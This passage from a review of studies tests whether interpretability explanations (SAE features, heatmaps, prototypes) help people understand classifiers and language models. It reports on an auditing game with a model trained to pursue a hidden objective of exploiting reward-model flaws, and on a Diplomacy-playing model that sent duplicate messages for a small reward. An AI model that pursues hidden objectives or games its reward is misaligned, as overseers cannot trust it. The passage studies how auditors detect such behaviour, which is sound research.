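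In a second experiment, the researchers could correct more than 30 percent of the classifier's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero. They showed crowd workers the misclassified images and asked whether a picture of this feature matched anything in them. The workers said yes for 71 percent of the images, compared with 17 percent for a random feature. Few other studies connect what people recognise with what a feature does. But a random feature is a weak comparison because it is probably inactive on the image. Workers might have matched active features that didn't cause the mistake just as often.

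Wong and colleagues also found a practical use for features themselves. Developers had retrained a classifier of toxic comments so that it would stop treating mentions of religious and other groups as signs of toxicity. The words that activated its features suggested that it now treated such mentions as signs that a comment was harmless. The researchers tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version of the classifier had classified correctly. The sparse version then classified 74 percent of them as harmless, compared with 62 percent for the original version. The explanation led the researchers to a correct prediction about new inputs, but nobody tested whether others would have found the problem without it.

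### A newer test on text

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers that each based their answers on 20 learned patterns, and used a language model to help make the patterns easy to describe. People then predicted the classifiers' answers with and without explanations that used these patterns.

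| Explanation | Beer reviews: accuracy | Beer reviews: confidence (1–5) | News topics: accuracy | News topics: confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| The new method | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |
| Cockatiel, an older method | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |

These gains are large, but the design can't show how much of them came from understanding. People always predicted without explanations first, so practice may have improved their later predictions. They could also see the explanations while making those later predictions, so the explanations may have revealed the answers. If the highlighted words in a news story are all about football, a reader can guess that the classifier answered "sports" without knowing how it treats other stories.

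For beer reviews, people became more accurate but less confident when they had explanations, so anyone judging by confidence would have concluded that the explanations did harm.

### Feeling helped and being helped

The opposite mistake, trusting explanations that don't help, may be more common. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants on heatmaps and on prototypes, which explain a classifier's answer by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. In some studies, people saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. With one popular type of heatmap, they accepted 72 percent of a bird classifier's correct answers but also 67 percent of its wrong ones. If half the answers had been wrong, people would have judged only about 53 percent of all the answers correctly.

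In other studies, people saw heatmaps for four possible answers and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 71 percent of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly. When the classifier had made a mistake, which is when people most needed help, they were right only 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

People still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would use a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percent more accurate, or 10.9 percent when the stakes were high. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning their scores.

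*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for ratings that are too fine-grained and for hiding numbers that prototype models use to reach their answers. The objection about hidden numbers doesn't affect the heatmap results.

For many newer systems, the only evidence of usefulness is people's opinions. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses a language model to name the features behind an image classifier's answer and summarise their roles. Twenty-one volunteers rated its explanations of eight images. They called the summaries helpful for understanding the answer in 75 percent of their responses, but more helpful than the descriptions of the separate features in only 33 percent.

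One explanation shows why such ratings are weak evidence. A feature labeled as parallel wooden cylindrical objects contributed to the answer "cheeseburger", and the highlighted part of the photograph was the French fries. The language model's explanation was that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. This may be right, but the language model's instructions listed shared appearance and frequent co-occurrence as possible reasons, so it could probably have produced sensible-sounding explanations for many other mismatches. Kůr and colleagues could have asked people to predict whether the classifier would still answer "cheeseburger" with the fries removed from the photograph, and then checked.

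### Investigating language models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of people investigating a language model, an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the same kind of hidden motive that auditing agents later looked for with NLAs. Four teams of researchers who didn't know about this training then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and its cause.

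The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found its hidden objective. Their methods included examining SAE features, trying to provoke strange behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

The game shows that people can use features as part of a successful investigation, but not that they need them, because the team that failed lacked the training data as well as the model's internals. To separate the effect of the features from that of the data, researchers would have to give several teams the training data and let only some of them use SAE features. Experiments with automated auditors are easier to control and have been less encouraging. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAE features didn't help Claude predict behaviour, and *AuditBench* (2026) found that tools that read a model's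 internals did worse than the best tools that only send it prompts. People might still benefit from labels that a language model doesn't need.

Other studies have people explore features with software and then ask for their opinions of it. In *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), 12 computer science students used a program of that name to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and then explored a subject of their choice. Their average ratings on the ten survey questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The paper doesn't report how many students found a suitable feature, or how they would have done with a plain list of labels.

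Two worked examples in the same paper are more informative. In both, an expert ended up with a more accurate idea of a feature's scope than its label gave. The expert noticed that one of the strongest examples for a feature labeled as being about plants used "plant" to mean a factory. Another feature seemed to represent superheroes, but when the expert wrote sentences to test it, it activated for Harry Potter and not for Hercules. Li and colleagues could test whether most users manage this by asking them, before and after using the program, to predict which new sentences activate a feature.

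Such tests might well reveal problems. For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) interviewed five doctoral students who had used a similar program to study a news classifier. The students liked the program overall but found some features uninterpretable or hard to reproduce. A feature that had activated on a short passage might respond differently when users copied just that passage back into the program, because its activity had depended on words outside the passage.

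Eidt and Feldhus (2026) measured comprehension in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. Eighteen students looked at diagrams of a language model's internals, including circuits of features, alongside explanations written by another AI model, and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 95 percent for novices to 100 percent for experts. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the explanations made up for the novices' lack of experience. But no group saw the diagrams without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy. Even if the explanations did help, the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from the circuits and how much from the other model's skill at describing a diagram.

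### Using features to describe data

SAE features can also help people who aren't interested in the model itself. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) runs documents through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of its features each document activates. The features' labels then serve as tags for the documents. If a tag applies to 30 percent of the documents in one collection and 10 percent in another, it suggests a way the collections differ.

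For this to work, a label only has to be true of the documents, whether or not the feature affects what Llama writes. People can check the label by reading the documents. But a label that is too narrow can still mislead them. If a feature labeled "coffee" also responded to "coffin", a collection of obituaries would seem to be about drinks.

Jiang and colleagues used the method to compare Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. In comparisons like this one, two methods that used only language models processed seven to eight times as much text, and the differences they proposed were smaller on average. Comparing the methods separates the contribution of the features from that of a language model, since every method had the same answers. But language models wrote and checked the proposed differences, and nobody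 tested whether the results helped people do a task.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied records of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and used another model's SAE to find features that became more or less common during training. They grouped similar features and turned each group into a hypothesis, for example that the player increasingly adopts an emperor's persona. For comparison, a language model proposed hypotheses from summaries of the games.

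Three developers of the training system judged whether they would want to explore each hypothesis further. They said yes 85 percent of the time for groups of features, 63 percent for single features and 90 percent for the language model's hypotheses.

The researchers then asked 32 volunteers which of two excerpts came from later in training. The same pairs appeared with and without a hypothesis, so any improvement had to come from the hypothesis. Accuracy rose for seven of 12 hypotheses from groups of features, but only one of six from the language model.

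| Hypothesis | Source | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres of sovereignty | SAE features | +52 |
| Imperial role-play | SAE features | +35 |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages | SAE features | −28 |
| Growing focus on opposing Germany | language model | +41 |

The experts liked the language model's hypotheses most, but these rarely helped the volunteers. This may be partly because they described patterns that span a whole game, which a short excerpt can't show. The SAE results are mixed too. Even if the hypotheses made no difference, accuracy would have risen for about half of them by chance, and each one received only about 15 responses. Some of the largest gains are probably real, but the typical hypothesis may be of little use.

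Language models did much better than people at the same kind of task. They benefited significantly from 26 of 29 hypotheses based on groups of features, though their test was easier because one excerpt in each pair came from text that had activated the features. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models instead of people to simulate classifiers, describes such tests as an approximation that can't replace human studies.

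Even the volunteers who improved may not have had a concept of any feature. They learned from a hypothesis what to look for and whether it became more or less common. They could use that information without knowing which texts activate the features behind the hypothesis.

Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which fits 20 games with each set of instructions, but they describe only ten games with each. With ten games, the p-value would be about 0.05 to 0.07. In the comparison games, the model was given no other strategic advice in place of the hypotheses, so any sensible tips might have worked as well.

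The features were perhaps most useful in suggesting where to look. From one feature, the researchers learned that the player had begun sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward. While checking this by hand, they noticed that the player was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both, but the researchers had to suspect duplicates before they could search for them.
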